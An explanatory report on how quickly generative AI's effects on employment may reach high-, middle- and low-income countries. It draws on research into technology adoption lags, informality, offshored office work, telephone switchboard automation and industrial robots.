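# When AI's effects on jobs reach rich, middle-income and low-income countries, and how fast automation spreads

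## What has to happen before AI changes a country's jobs

Generative AI, such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is software that produces text, code, images or speech on request. Since ChatGPT's release in November 2022, economists have tried to work out how such software affects employment, mostly with data from a few rich countries. But 80 percent of the world's workers live in developing countries, according to the World Bank's *AI's impact on jobs may be smaller in developing countries*. If AI displaces workers, a large part of the question for people in developing countries is where that happens first and how much later it happens elsewhere.

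A government that has ten years between the first layoffs abroad and the first layoffs at home can watch what happens, retrain people and build a safety net, but it can do very little of that in six months.

### Four dates that are easy to confuse

People who say that AI has "reached" a country may have any of four dates in mind:

- The capability exists. Somewhere in the world, a system can do a task well enough and cheaply enough that an employer would consider using it.
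- The technology arrives. Someone in the country uses it for the first time. The years between a technology's invention and this first use are the country's adoption lag.
- Use becomes widespread. Economists speak of intensity of use, meaning how much a country uses a technology once it has arrived, relative to the size of its economy.
- Employment changes. Firms hire fewer people for some kind of work, or more people, or different ones.

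The wait between capability and arrival used to last decades. According to the World Bank's *World Development Report 2026* (2026), steam engines took about 80 years to reach lower-income countries, electricity 40 and the internet 20, whereas middle-income countries generated half of ChatGPT's traffic within six months of its launch. Anyone with a phone and a connection can open a chatbot, so the date of arrival is no longer very informative. But the date of capability can still differ between countries, because it depends on language. The World Bank notes that even the largest models perform far worse in African languages than in English or French, so a system that can handle a customer's complaint in English may be years from handling it in Hausa.

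Once AI is available in a country, its wide use still depends on electricity, internet connections, skills and money. *Disruption without Dividend?* (2026), by Gmyrek, Viollaz and Winkler of the International Labour Organization (ILO, the United Nations' labour agency) and the World Bank, gives the example of shop assistants, who make up 6.7 percent of employment in Poland and 5.1 percent in Guinea-Bissau. AI could help them with stock-keeping and customers in either country, but nearly all the Polish assistants have internet access, compared with 4.3 percent of those in Guinea-Bissau. Many firms can also use AI without changing much of their work. A firm whose manager asks a chatbot to draft letters counts as a user, and so does a firm that has rebuilt its claims department around AI, but only the claims department is likely to need fewer people.

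Even heavy use of AI may not change employment quickly, and the speed differs between countries for reasons that have little to do with technology, such as wages and the size of businesses. *The Jagged Global Economy* (Murugan, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) puts the average monthly white-collar wage at $7,778 in the United States and $1,740 in India, after adjusting for local prices. Software that saves an hour of office work therefore saves an American employer much more money than an Indian one. The gap is even wider without the price adjustment, which is how it looks to a firm that buys its software in dollars. In poorer countries, a shopkeeper who starts doing the accounts with a chatbot usually had no bookkeeper to dismiss, because most businesses are very small. According to the World Bank, almost 90 percent of workers in low-income and lower-middle-income countries are in businesses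 with fewer than ten people, and more than half of all workers are self-employed.

The events that mark the four dates can also happen in different countries. If an American bank automates its customer support, the jobs lost may be in Manila, even if nobody there uses AI.

### How differently the income groups work

Most comparisons between countries use the World Bank's income groups, which are based on gross national income per person. Our World in Data's *World Bank income groups* (2026) lists the groups for the year to June 2027, which use incomes from 2025. Low-income countries had $1,175 or less per person, lower-middle-income countries up to $4,635, upper-middle-income countries up to $14,375, and high-income countries more than that.

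A country's income group can change in the middle of a study. In July 2026 the Philippines and Viet Nam moved from lower-middle to upper-middle income, according to the World Bank's *Who moves up and why?* (2026). Togo left the low-income group largely because a census lowered its population estimate, which raised its calculated income per head. The low-income group has also shrunk, from 30 percent of economies in 1987 to 11 percent now. So "lower-middle-income countries" means a different set of countries in a 2024 paper than in a 2027 paper, and only the earlier set includes the Philippines, which matters a great deal for outsourced office work.

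The work people do differs widely between countries. Murugan and colleagues sorted employment using ISCO, the international standard classification of occupations, and counted managers, professionals, technicians and clerks as office and knowledge workers. They found that these workers make up 61 percent of employment in the United States, 14 percent in India and 5 percent in Mozambique. Farming accounts for 0.4 percent of employment in the United States, 35 percent in India and 73 percent in Mozambique.

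If AI eliminated one office job in ten in each country, the United States would lose about 6 percent of all its jobs, India 1.4 percent and Mozambique half a percent. Much of the expectation that AI will affect poorer countries less rests on this arithmetic, which is also used in the national exposure scores that economists publish.

Job counts, however, understate how much losing office work could matter. White-collar workers earn 30 percent of all wages in India, about twice their share of employment. Gmyrek and colleagues add that office jobs make up a disproportionate share of the good skilled jobs in low- and lower-middle-income countries, and that many women in today's rich countries first entered employment through clerical work. Losing these jobs could close off one of the few routes to a secure wage, even if national employment barely changed.

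### Why a lost job may not show up as unemployment

The unemployment rate is the obvious place to look for displacement in rich countries, but it is a bad guide in poorer ones because most people there work informally, outside labour law, tax records and social insurance. Our World in Data (2026) stresses that informality is a feature of the job, not the worker, so the same woman can hold a formal job in the morning and an informal one in the evening. Informal work made up 57.9 percent of employment worldwide, according to the UN Statistics Division's *Decent work and economic growth*. The share is 90.2 percent in low-income countries and 83.4 percent in lower-middle-income countries, according to ILO figures that Macao News published.

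A records clerk in Maputo whose employer no longer needs her has no unemployment benefit and probably few savings, since about two in three workers in low-income countries are poor, by the same ILO figures. She can't afford to spend months looking for another office job, so she might sell phone credit on the street. Labour force surveys typically count anyone who worked at least one hour in the week as employed, so she still counts as employed and the unemployment rate doesn't change. But she earns less, perhaps much less, and so do the other vendors on the street, who now share their customers with her.

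World unemployment, which Lennon (2026) projects at 4.9 percent for 2026, can therefore stay flat through considerable disruption. The unemployed share of the population varies less between income groups than the informal share does, and *opportunities in world of work* (2025) concludes that the unemployment rate is a limited indicator for comparing them. Earnings, hours and the share of workers in formal jobs are better indicators, where data on them exist.

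Parts of the Middle East and North Africa are exceptions. Youth unemployment there exceeds 25 to 30 percent, and the World Bank reports that it is concentrated among educated young people entering the labour market. A fall in office hiring might well show up in the unemployment figures there, because these young people would wait longer for a first job.

### One job, four words

Business process outsourcing means contracting out office work such as customer support, bookkeeping and claims handling, often to another country. The industry employs about 1.3 million people in the Philippines. One of them might be a call-centre agent who answers questions from an American bank's customers.

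A customer service agent's job has high exposure if AI could do or speed up many of its tasks, such as looking up a balance, explaining a fee or summarizing a call. Researchers measure exposure by splitting an occupation into tasks, scoring how far AI could do each one, and averaging the scores. The result describes only what the technology could do. Murugan and colleagues call their own national measure "not a forecast of adoption, wages, or net employment losses", and the same caution applies to a single occupation, because an agent's job can be highly exposed for years without her employer buying any AI.

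Automation means that a machine or program does a task that a worker used to do. If a bank's chatbot resets passwords and no agent sees those requests, the bank has automated that task, but not the agents' whole job.

Augmentation means a tool makes a worker more productive while she keeps the task. For example, a program might listen to a call-centre agent's calls and suggest answers, which she can use or ignore. Murugan and colleagues cite a study of such a program in a large call centre by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, which found that agents resolved 15 percent more issues per hour, with larger gains for the less experienced.

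Displacement is a fall in employment or hiring for a kind of work because technology does it. Automation does not always cause displacement, and augmentation sometimes can. If AI makes call-centre agents 15 percent more productive, 87 agents can handle the calls that used to take 100. If the number of calls stays the same, the centre needs 13 fewer people, even though AI has taken over none of their tasks. If cheaper support leads the bank to offer more of it and calls rise by 15 percent, all 100 keep their jobs. The World Bank calls this a productivity effect, because lower costs raise demand and meeting that demand requires labour. It also describes a reinstatement effect, in which AI creates new tasks, such as checking the chatbot's answers. Whether employment falls depends on the balance of these forces, which can differ between two countries using the same tool.

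Using skills surveys, Gmyrek and colleagues found that workers in developing countries perform substantially fewer analytical, non-routine tasks than people with the same job title in rich countries. An exposure score that assumes identical tasks everywhere will therefore be too high for developing countries.

### Separating AI from everything else

Hiring also falls for reasons other than AI, such as interest rates, pandemics and trade disputes. To separate AI's effect from these, economists usually use a difference-in-differences comparison, which compares how two groups changed after an event that strongly affected only one of them.

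In a made-up example, a country's employers advertise 1,000 call-centre jobs a month before ChatGPT's release and 700 two years later, a drop of 30 percent. Over the same period, adverts for electricians, whose work chatbots barely affect, fall from 1,000 to 900, a drop of 10 percent. If the drop for electricians reflects the general state of the economy, subtracting it from the call-centre drop leaves 20 percentage points, or 200 adverts a month, as the estimated effect of AI.

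This method is reliable only if the two groups would have moved in parallel without ChatGPT. If call centres had hired too many people during the pandemic and would have cut back anyway, the method would wrongly attribute the cutback to AI. Researchers can check whether the groups moved in parallel before ChatGPT's release, but even if they did, that doesn't prove they would have continued to. Shu Yu and Xianguo Huang's *Who Takes the Hit?*, which the Asian research office AMRO (2026) featured in a July seminar, applies the method to 555 million online job adverts, with ChatGPT's release as the event.

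Two limits matter especially for comparisons between countries. The subtraction removes any effect AI has equally on both groups, such as higher demand across the whole economy. The data also can't show whether call-centre job adverts in Manila fell because a Philippine company adopted AI or because its American customer did.

### Three possible orders

Researchers have given reasons to expect three different sequences of job displacement, if any occurs.

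AI may change jobs in rich countries first, because they adopt it first and have the most office work. Gabriel Demombynes, Jörg Langbein and Michael Weber argued this on the World Bank's blog after studying jobs in 25 countries with a combined population of 3.5 billion. Workers in low-income countries were much less exposed to AI, and patchy electricity and internet access reduced their exposure further. The researchers expect the effects there to be smaller and to appear more slowly.

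Countries that export office services may feel the change early, whatever their own income or use of AI, because their customers are in countries that adopt early. Offshoring, or moving work to another country within a company or through a contractor, makes jobs in the Philippines and India depend on decisions made in New York and London. Egypt, Jordan and Morocco have also positioned themselves as regional hubs for service exports, and the World Bank names them as places where displacement of workers could have substantial consequences.

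Finally, Gmyrek and colleagues argue that poorer countries may get the losses before the gains because of who has an internet connection. Even in poor countries, people whose office jobs AI could automate mostly work online already, so limited internet access elsewhere in the country doesn't protect them. Among university graduates in low-income countries, 13.2 percent have jobs at risk of automation, and 72 percent of those at risk are connected. Many of the people whom AI could make more productive, such as shop assistants in Guinea-Bissau, can't benefit because they are not connected.

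Each order implies something that one could go and look for:

| Order | What one would observe | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Rich countries first | Hiring for exposed office jobs falls in high-income countries, and later in poorer ones as their own firms take up AI | Equally early falls in countries whose firms hardly use AI |
| Service exporters early | Offices that serve foreign customers cut hiring while offices that serve local customers do not; the timing follows adoption in the customers' countries | Export offices keep hiring long after their customers have automated similar work at home |
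| Losses before gains in poorer countries | Clerical hiring or pay falls while output and earnings per worker in shops, transport and other augmentable work stay flat | Earnings and output in augmentable work rise before clerical hiring falls |

A table can hide how these predictions overlap. "Rich countries first" and "service exporters early" imply different timing for the Filipino agent with the American customers, but they can imply the same timing for a clerk in a Mozambican ministry. "Losses before gains" is about the order of two effects inside one country, so it could hold whether AI affects that country early or late. A large country could also follow several timetables at once. India has export offices that depend on foreign clients and a much larger domestic economy that does not. More than a third of its workers are on farms, where decisions made in either export or domestic offices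 have little direct effect.

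## How long earlier technologies took to spread between countries

One reason people expect AI to change jobs in rich countries first is that, for two centuries, rich countries have usually started using new machines earlier than poor countries and then used more of them. The length of the delay and the size of the gap in use are separate questions, and most of what economists know about either comes from one dataset.

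*The CHAT Dataset* (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) describes the Cross-country Historical Adoption of Technology dataset, which covers 104 technologies in 161 countries from about 1800 to 2003. Many entries are quantities, such as ship tonnage, the number of tractors, or the tons of steel a country made in a particular kind of furnace.

Earlier researchers preferred to measure the share of potential users who had adopted a technology. In 1957, Zvi Griliches tracked the share of American corn land planted with hybrid seed and found an S-shaped curve, which rose slowly, then fast, then flattened as the last farmers adopted it. Shares are easy to understand, but measuring them requires deciding who could have adopted the technology and then surveying those people, which has been done for few technologies in few countries. Shares also don't distinguish a farm with one tractor from a farm with ten. Counts,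 such as the total number of tractors, reflect both the number of users and how much each of them uses. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion*, found that the S-shape disappears once the data include both.

The simplest way to compare countries is to find when the United States last used a technology as intensively as another country does now. *World Technology Usage Lags* (Comin, Hobijn and Rovito, 2006) did this for ten technologies in 185 countries. *How Do New Technologies Diffuse?* (Fink, Menéndez and Raffo, 2026), a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization (WIPO, a UN agency), gives the example of Viet Nam, which had as many personal computers per person in 1994 as the United States had in 1980. This 14-year lag could mean that computers arrived late in Viet Nam, or that they arrived early and sold slowly.

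### Reading a delay from the bend in a curve

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, found a way to tell late arrival from slow sales. If one plots the use of a technology over time on a logarithmic scale, the curves for different countries have much the same shape, but some sit further to the right and some sit lower. Without a correction for labour costs, their equation for a country's curve is roughly:

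ln(use) = V + ln(GDP) + b·t + k·ln(t − D)

Here t is the number of years since the invention and D is the country's adoption lag. V sets the height of the country's curve. b and k describe the technology, and the method assumes they are the same in every country. The equation includes GDP because a bigger economy buys more in general.

Raising D by ten years moves the bend in the curve ten years to the right. Lowering V moves the whole curve down by the same distance at every date. Because the scale is logarithmic, the country then permanently uses a fixed fraction, say half, of what it otherwise would. Comin and Martí Mestieri later used V to estimate intensity of use.

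Researchers can estimate the adoption lag even when nobody recorded the first use, because the last term in the equation grows quickly at first and then much more slowly. If k is 1, the term raises use of the technology by about 20 percent a year five years after it arrives, but by only 2 percent a year after fifty years. So if two countries have the same income growth, and one country's curve is still bending sharply while the other's has straightened out, the technology must have reached the first country more recently.

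Comin and Hobijn (2008), in an earlier version of the paper, illustrate this with steam and motor ships. The American curve is already rather flat when the data begin, which implies that the ships arrived in 1813. Argentina's curve is steeper and implies 1868, Japan's is steeper still and implies 1901, and Nigeria's implies 1959. Japan started later than Argentina, but its curve is higher because it came to use more ships for its size. These dates are the ones that best fit each curve as a whole, and they need not match the year the first steamship entered service. The adoption lags in this literature can differ from the actual wait for first use in the same way.

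### Shorter waits and wider gaps

Across 15 technologies and 166 countries, Comin and Hobijn estimated an average lag of 45 years between a technology's invention and its adoption. In the 2008 version of their paper, they found that this lag fell by an average of 4.3 years for each decade later a technology was invented. The trend was almost as steep before 1950 as after, so computers and modern globalization can't have started it.

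Differences between technologies accounted for 54 percent of the variation in lags, and differences between countries for 18 percent. Still, Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that countries that ranked high in the use of one technology tended to rank high in the others too. Hong Kong, South Korea, Taiwan and Singapore were exceptions. Their lags were often longer than sub-Saharan Africa's for technologies invented before 1950, but shorter than Latin America's for newer ones.

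Comin and Mestieri (2017), in *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere, Why Has Income Diverged?*, extended the method to 25 technologies in 139 countries to study how adoption lags and intensity of use had changed over time. They compared 17 "Western" countries, a group that includes Japan, with everyone else. For a technology invented a century later, the adoption lag was about half as long in the Western countries and about a third as long elsewhere, so the gap in lags narrowed. But the other countries' intensity of use, relative to the Western countries, fell by about 0.5 percent for each year later that a technology was invented, or nearly 40 percent over a century.

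Comin and Mestieri then fed these trends into a model of economic growth. In 1820 the average income in Western countries was 1.9 times the average elsewhere, and by 2000 it was 7.2 times. They attributed 80 percent of this divergence to adoption lags and intensity together in their 2013 working paper, and about 75 percent in the 2017 text. Late arrival mattered most in the nineteenth century, when it accounts for half of the growing income gap in the model. In the twentieth century the lags shortened, and less intensive use outside the West became the larger factor. Had intensity not diverged, the model's income ratio in 2000 would have been almost the same as in 1820.

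I would treat the 80 percent as a result of the model more than a fact about history. Poor countries may use little technology for the same reasons that they are poor, such as bad schools or bad government, and the simulation can't separate these causes. It also assumes that the 25 technologies represent everything invented since the Industrial Revolution. The more important finding for AI is that arrival and use moved in opposite directions for most of two centuries. That finding holds under several changes to the method, including letting demand for technology rise faster than income.

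### WIPO's update

Fink and colleagues added wind and solar power, electric cars and three generations of mobile networks, bringing the total to 31 technologies in 139 countries. They found an average lag of 41 years, falling from 50 years for technologies from before 1950 to 15 years for those from after 2000. They also report that developing economies use technologies 53 percent as intensively as advanced economies, with signs of convergence for the newest technologies.

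Selected results show both how fast arrival has become and what the hopeful part depends on:

| Technology (year of invention) | What the data count | Average lag, years | Average intensity (advanced economies = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rail freight (1825) | Tons carried times distance | 75 | 74 |
| Telephone (1876) | Telephones | 51 | 28 |
| Electricity (1882) | Power generated | 49 | 46 |
| Cars (1885) | Cars | 39 | 24 |
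| Personal computers (1973) | Computers | 14 | 50 |
| Mobile phones (1973) | Users | 14 | 43 |
| Internet (1983) | Users | 6 | 44 |
| 3G (2001) | People within reach of a network | 7 | 98 |
| 4G (2009) | People within reach of a network | 2 | 135 |

The jump at the bottom of the table coincides with a switch from measuring use to measuring coverage. The 4G figure includes anyone who lives near a 4G mast, even if they have never owned a phone. The mobile phone and internet figures include only users, and for those technologies the average is still below half of the advanced level. The evidence for convergence therefore shows that networks now cover people in poorer countries, which is progress, but it doesn't show that they use the networks as much as people in richer countries do. WIPO's *World Intellectual Property Report 2026* (2026) nevertheless presents the same results as a "dramatic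 reversal" of the widening gap.

The headline lag of 15 years looks closer to the average for all technologies in the sample invented since 1950, about 17 years, than to the average for those invented after 2000. The only ones from after 2000 are 3G and 4G, with lags of 7 and 2 years. The headline figure of 53 percent seems to be an average over all countries, including the advanced ones, whose score is set at 100. Without them it would be about 43 percent, and one of the paper's regressions gives 44 percent.

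### Late arrival and thin use in numbers

Suppose a technology reaches one country 5 years after its invention and another after 15 years. In the long run, its use is 100 in the first country and 53 in the second. Once the technology arrives in either country, its use closes half of the remaining gap to the long-run level every five years. If the technology arrives D years after its invention and its long-run level of use is I, then its use t years after invention is I × (1 − 0.5^((t − D)/5)) for t ≥ D.

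An imaginary third country helps divide the gap between them. It waits 15 years but then uses the technology as heavily as the first. The difference between the first country and the imaginary one is due to late arrival, and the rest of the gap is due to lighter use.

| Years since invention | Early and heavy | Late but heavy (imaginary) | Late and thin | Gap | Due to late arrival | Due to thin use |
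|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 50 | 0 | 0 | 50 | 50 (100%) | 0 (0%) |
| 20 | 87.5 | 50 | 26.5 | 61 | 37.5 (61%) | 23.5 (39%) |
| 40 | 99 | 97 | 51 | 48 | 2 (5%) | 46 (95%) |

The choice of imaginary country affects how much of the gap at 20 years is attributed to late arrival and how much to thin use. If the imaginary country gets the technology early but uses it thinly, late arrival accounts for only a third of the gap. After 40 years the choice hardly matters, because thin use accounts for almost the whole gap either way.

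The example also shows how two findings that seem to contradict each other can both be true. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito found that, within a typical technology, countries converge by about 4 percent a year. In the example, the gap narrows from 61 to 48 as the latecomer catches up, which is convergence within one technology. Comparing technologies, Comin and Mestieri found divergence, with a larger gap remaining at the end for cars than for railways.

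If the technology had arrived in both countries at once, instead of ten years apart, use would still differ widely. After ten years, the first country would be at 75 and the second at about 40. This case probably fits chatbots better, since WIPO reports that generative AI had users in virtually every country within days of ChatGPT's release.

### Phones, the internet and leapfrogging

Mobile phones are the usual example of a technology that poorer countries adopted quickly. Kenny and Yang (2022), in *Technology and Development*, extended the CHAT data to 2020 and compared the poorest fifth of countries with the richest fifth. Mobile subscriptions per person in the poorest fifth were 64 percent of those in the richest, up from nothing in 1980. The figure was 26 percent for internet access and only 3 percent for fixed telephones.

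These figures are per person, whereas Comin and Mestieri adjust for the size of the economy, so a poor country can look far behind on these figures and close to normal on theirs. Kenny and Yang also separate technologies that people mostly consume, such as phones, televisions and vaccines, from those that mostly serve production, such as tractors and electricity, and I think this distinction matters more for jobs. Use of consumption technologies converged strongly across countries. Production technologies converged more slowly, and some did not converge at all. For example, electricity consumption per person in the poorest fifth was 2.7 percent of the richest fifth's level in 1970 and 2.5 percent in 2010. A chatbot can be either kind, and someone who uses one for homework or advice about a rash adds to a country's usage figures without changing anyone's job.

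Internet use is still very uneven, more than four decades after the invention date in the WIPO data. According to WIPO's *Connect, adopt, absorb*, a chapter of its 2026 report, 74 percent of people worldwide used the internet in 2025, with rates of 92 percent in Europe and 36 percent in Africa. Connection quality also differs. About 74 percent of Europeans live within reach of a 5G network, compared with 12 percent of Africans. WIPO names affordability as the main barrier in developing economies, and limited digital skills reduce what people can do once they are online.

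Countries sometimes skip a stage of technology that richer countries went through, which is called leapfrogging. The standard example is the spread of mobile phones in places that never had many landlines. Another is Kenya's M-Pesa, which lets people send money with a basic phone and no internet access, in places where many had no access to formal financial services. If AI spread like this, a poor country might go from paper records to AI without decades of office computing in between.

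Comin argues in *The Evolution of Technology Diffusion and the Great Divergence* that such cases are exceptional. Firms usually find a profitable use for a new technology because they know an older one that did something similar, and countries that adopted the older one have more people with that knowledge. Using a phone takes little knowledge, whereas reorganizing a warehouse around software requires somebody who understands both. A shop that keeps its accounts in a notebook also has no digital records for an AI system to read. The counterargument is that AI can itself supply some of the missing knowledge, for example by explaining in plain language how to set up a spreadsheet. None of the technologies in CHAT could do that, so the historical data can't show how much it helps.

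### From leading firms to the rest

A national figure for intensity of use averages across firms that may have little in common. Fink and colleagues summarize two kinds of explanation for why some firms adopt later than others. The first is that firms differ in size, skills and ownership, so the technology pays off sooner for some of them. The second is that firms react to each other. They learn from early adopters, or find adopting less profitable once their competitors have done it.

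The World Bank has tried to measure the differences between firms that an average hides. Its Firm-level Adoption of Technology survey records the methods that firms use for particular business functions. *Bridging the Technological Divide* (Cirera, Comin and Cruz, 2022) reports that many firms with computers and internet access still rely mostly on less sophisticated methods. A survey covering only computers would count all of these firms as adopters.

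Firms within one country differ widely in the technology they use. In Senegal, formal firms use significantly more sophisticated technology than informal ones, and smaller firms across the surveyed countries invested less in digital tools during the Covid pandemic. Cirera and colleagues also found no sign of leapfrogging in sector-specific technologies, even in agriculture, where digital platforms let farmers rent tractors they can't afford to buy.

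Some industries are much closer to the technological frontier than the rest of their country. In clothing manufacture, for example, the technology gaps between exporting countries are relatively small. This suggests that a country's low average use of technology is a poor guide to how much its exporters use. It may also be a poor guide to office jobs. Clerks in poor countries tend to work in banks, ministries and larger companies, which could use AI heavily even if the many tiny businesses around them don't use it at all. A large share of clerical jobs would then be affected even though the country's average intensity of AI use stayed low.

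Cirera and colleagues found that firms with weaker technological capabilities tend to overrate how advanced they are. If the same is true of AI, surveys in which firms rate their own AI use will make poorer countries look closer to the frontier than they are.

### How much the estimates can bear

The technologies in these studies are not a random sample. Comin and Mestieri chose 25 of the 104 technologies in CHAT because the data on them covered both rich and poor countries and the early years of diffusion. This favours technologies that spread widely enough to be counted in many places. If a technology never took hold in a country, there is no diffusion curve from which to estimate a lag, so the average leaves out the longest delays. The WIPO data cover about 30 technologies for each advanced economy and about 12 for each African country.

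Estimates of how long the internet took to spread between countries may differ so much because some leave out many countries. Fink and colleagues found an average of 6 years across 43 countries, while the World Bank's figure for lower-income countries is 20 years. The World Bank's figure is more relevant to a Mozambican ministry that wants to know how much time it has before AI affects jobs.

The date of invention is also partly a matter of choice. Fink and colleagues date the electric car from a General Motors prototype in 1973 and get an average lag of 37 years. If they had counted from when carmakers first sold modern electric cars in large numbers, the lag would have been much shorter. Similarly, generative AI took days to spread if counted from the release of ChatGPT, but years if counted from the first language models.

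The method estimates when a technology arrived from the bend in the curve, so it fails when the data begin long after arrival and show only the straight part. It also fails when the data are noisy or when wars and decolonization disrupted the curve, as in some African countries. Comin and Hobijn discarded an estimate if it implied that a country adopted a technology more than ten years before its invention, or if the margin of error was too large. They kept about two-thirds of their estimates. Fink and colleagues kept 57 percent overall, but only 98 of 251 (39 percent) for the three mobile networks that their evidence of convergence depends on.

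Comin and Mestieri's comparison groups also don't match income groups well. Their main results compare 17 countries with all others, which puts South Korea and Singapore in the same group as Mozambique. The results show how far the rest of the world trailed the early industrializers, but they are much less useful for estimating how long a low-income country waits after a middle-income one. The intensity figures also can't be read as machine counts, because in Comin and Mestieri's model a 1 percent rise in intensity raises the output produced with a technology by about 4.6 percent. A country at 53 percent may therefore have far fewer than half as many tractors as its income would suggest. My worked example treats 53 percent as a plain ratio, so it probably understates the effect of using a technology less intensively.

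### Whether AI belongs to the same family

Adoption lags estimated for technologies such as steamships, even if accurate, may not apply to software sold over the internet, because nobody has to ship it or build a factory for it. WIPO says language models spread fast because they run on an existing network, while electric cars have to wait for charging stations. In the models of Comin and his co-authors, the adoption lag also reflects how old a country's best version of a technology is, because poor countries often went on using older machines. An online AI service can release its newest version on the same day to every customer who can pay for it.

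I think this is a good reason not to use the 45-year average, or even the 15-year one, to forecast when AI will arrive, but a much weaker reason to set aside the record on how intensively countries use a technology after it arrives. AI runs on older technologies that poorer countries still use much less. The internet is probably the closest comparison in the data. It arrived quickly by historical standards, but Comin estimates that its penetration in the median non-Western country was still about a third of the Western level.

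If AI spreads as the internet did, the historical record suggests that domestic firms in rich countries will change first. Firms in poorer countries will change later, mostly because use there spreads slowly and stays limited. But the record is little help in predicting what will happen to offices that serve foreign customers. Each curve in CHAT tracks the use of a technology within one country, so if an American bank's chatbot replaced agents in Manila, the Philippine curve would not change.

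## What earlier automation did to jobs at home and abroad

To measure how a technology affected workers, economists have to match records of where and when it arrived with records of who had a job. They have managed this for only a few waves of automation. Some studies follow workers in the country that installed the machines, and others follow workers in countries that sold goods to it.

### Telephone operators in the United States

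In early telephone exchanges, an operator connected every call by plugging wires into a switchboard. Mechanical switching let callers make the connection themselves by turning a dial. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) dates the invention to March 1889. AT&T, which dominated American telephone service, installed its first dial telephones in Norfolk, Virginia, in November 1919 and converted its last exchange, on an island off California, in June 1978. AT&T therefore took more than 30 years to start using mechanical switching and almost 59 more to finish installing it, all within one rich country.

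AT&T had plenty of capital and skilled engineers, and it made its own equipment, so none of the usual obstacles explains the delay. Feigenbaum and Gross attribute the early part of the delay to the many other activities that depended on the operators, including pricing, billing and the design of the exchanges. Switching an exchange over took only a few minutes, but the company needed two or three years beforehand to get regulators' approval, hand out new telephones and print new directories.

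The later part of the delay had more to do with the size of towns. An exchange with 100 subscribers has 4,950 possible connections between them, and one with 10,000 has about 50 million. Operators therefore became very expensive in big cities, while a small town could manage with a few for decades. AT&T had 32 percent of its telephones on dial by 1930 and 60 percent by 1940. Local managers also made their own decisions, so similar places could switch to dial at very different times. Lawrence, Massachusetts, switched in 1924 and Lowell, ten miles away, in 1939.

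Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) used these differences in timing to estimate how the machine affected jobs. In *Answering the Call of Automation*, they compared 261 smaller cities that converted by 1940 with more than 2,500 that did not. After a city converted, the number of young women working as operators fell almost immediately by 50 to 80 percent. The lost jobs were about 2 percent of all jobs held by young, white, American-born women, the group from which AT&T hired nearly all its operators. Up to 40 percent of operators left each year, so many more women had entered work through the job than held it at any one time.

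Following the operators themselves was harder, because most women changed their names when they married. The researchers used family trees on a genealogy website to trace about 27,000 operators from one census to the next. Operators over 25 whose city converted were about 7 percentage points less likely to be working at the next census, compared with similar women and with operators elsewhere. Operators of all ages who were still working were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

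Young women who reached working age after the conversion did much better. Their employment rate did not measurably fall, because more of them became typists, secretaries and waitresses, often in industries that had not employed secretaries before. However, the estimates only just rule out a fall as large as the loss of operator jobs itself, so a smaller fall is possible. The recovery seems to have failed in cities that depended on manufacturing and in places where the Great Depression had cut demand.

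Whether other countries would see the same results probably depends on whether their offices are hiring, as American offices were. The share of American women working outside farming who had white-collar jobs rose from about 20 percent in 1900 to nearly 50 percent by 1950. In a country with few formal office jobs, young people who can no longer become operators have fewer other jobs open to them.

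### Robots in American and Chinese cities

An industrial robot is a machine that can be reprogrammed to do several manual tasks, such as welding, painting and packing, without a human operator. Nobody has good records of how many robots each town has, so most studies estimate the number from the town's industries. If a country's carmakers add ten robots per thousand workers and no other industry adds any, a town with 20 percent of its workers in car plants has an estimated exposure of two robots per thousand workers, and a town with 2 percent has an exposure of 0.2. Researchers then compare changes in employment between towns with different exposure, usually using industry shares from before the robots arrived.

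In *Robots and Jobs* (2020), Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated how robots affected employment in American local labour markets from 1990 to 2007. American firms might buy robots because of a domestic problem that also reduces employment, such as bad labour relations. To avoid attributing those job losses to robots, Acemoglu and Restrepo measured each area's exposure by how fast the same industries in Europe adopted robots. They found that one more robot in an area reduced employment there by about six workers, including people in shops and construction whose employers lost customers.

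Comparing areas misses the benefit the whole country gets from cheaper goods. Acemoglu and Restrepo used a model of trade between areas to include that benefit, which lowered their estimate of the national loss to about 3.3 workers per robot. MIT Sloan puts the total at about 400,000 jobs. The local estimate depends much less on the model than the national one does.

Studies of other rich countries found different results. Dauth and colleagues found no effect of robots on total employment in Germany, although robots accounted for 23 percent of the fall in manufacturing jobs there over two decades. Koch and colleagues found that Spanish manufacturers that adopted robots created jobs on balance. Part of the difference may be that the Spanish study compares firms, and a firm with robots can hire more people by taking business from competitors, which then hire fewer.

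Robot use in China grew mostly after 2010, whereas the American and European robot stock had already grown fourfold between 1993 and 2007. In *How Do Workers Adjust to Robots?*, Giuntella, Lu and Wang (2024) followed 7,098 Chinese wage workers outside farming from 2010 to 2016. They used the same kind of exposure measure, but could observe each worker before and after robots spread in the worker's city.

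The study found that a one standard deviation increase in exposure, a measure of how much exposure typically varied between cities and years, lowered a worker's chance of being employed by 5.4 percentage points, from an average of 81 percent. Workers with no more than a middle school education lost the most, and there was no significant effect on people with college degrees. Older workers were more likely to retire early, and younger ones took more technical training.

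Among those who kept their jobs, hourly pay fell 8 percent and hours rose 8 percent, so they worked longer for about the same annual earnings. The pay results are less reliable than the employment results, because workers reported their own pay and a fault in the 2016 survey left out the earnings of people who had not changed jobs. The American and Chinese estimates use different units, so they don't show whether a robot eliminates more jobs in China than in the United States.

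China's wave of automation came around 15 years after the American one. But the Chinese study shows that a middle-income country can lose jobs to its own robots within a few years of installing them, while it still has fewer robots per worker than the United States or Europe.

### Where the robots are now

China has bought more industrial robots than any other country in every year since 2013. The International Federation of Robotics' *Five Million Robots now Operate in Factories Globally* gives these figures for 2025:

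| Country | Robots installed in 2025 | Change from 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| China | 354,000 | +20% |
| United States | almost 38,500 | +12% |
| Japan | 36,219 | −19% |
| South Korea | 30,000 | −1% |
| Germany | under 25,000 | −8% |
| India | almost 10,500 | +15% |
| Mexico | under 5,200 | −7% |
| Brazil | almost 4,300 | +38% |

China installed 59 percent of the world total. India, Mexico and Brazil, which together have about 1.8 billion people, installed some 3 percent. China's robots go mainly to the electronics, car, and metal and machinery industries, according to Xinhua's *China remains world's largest industrial robot market* (2026).

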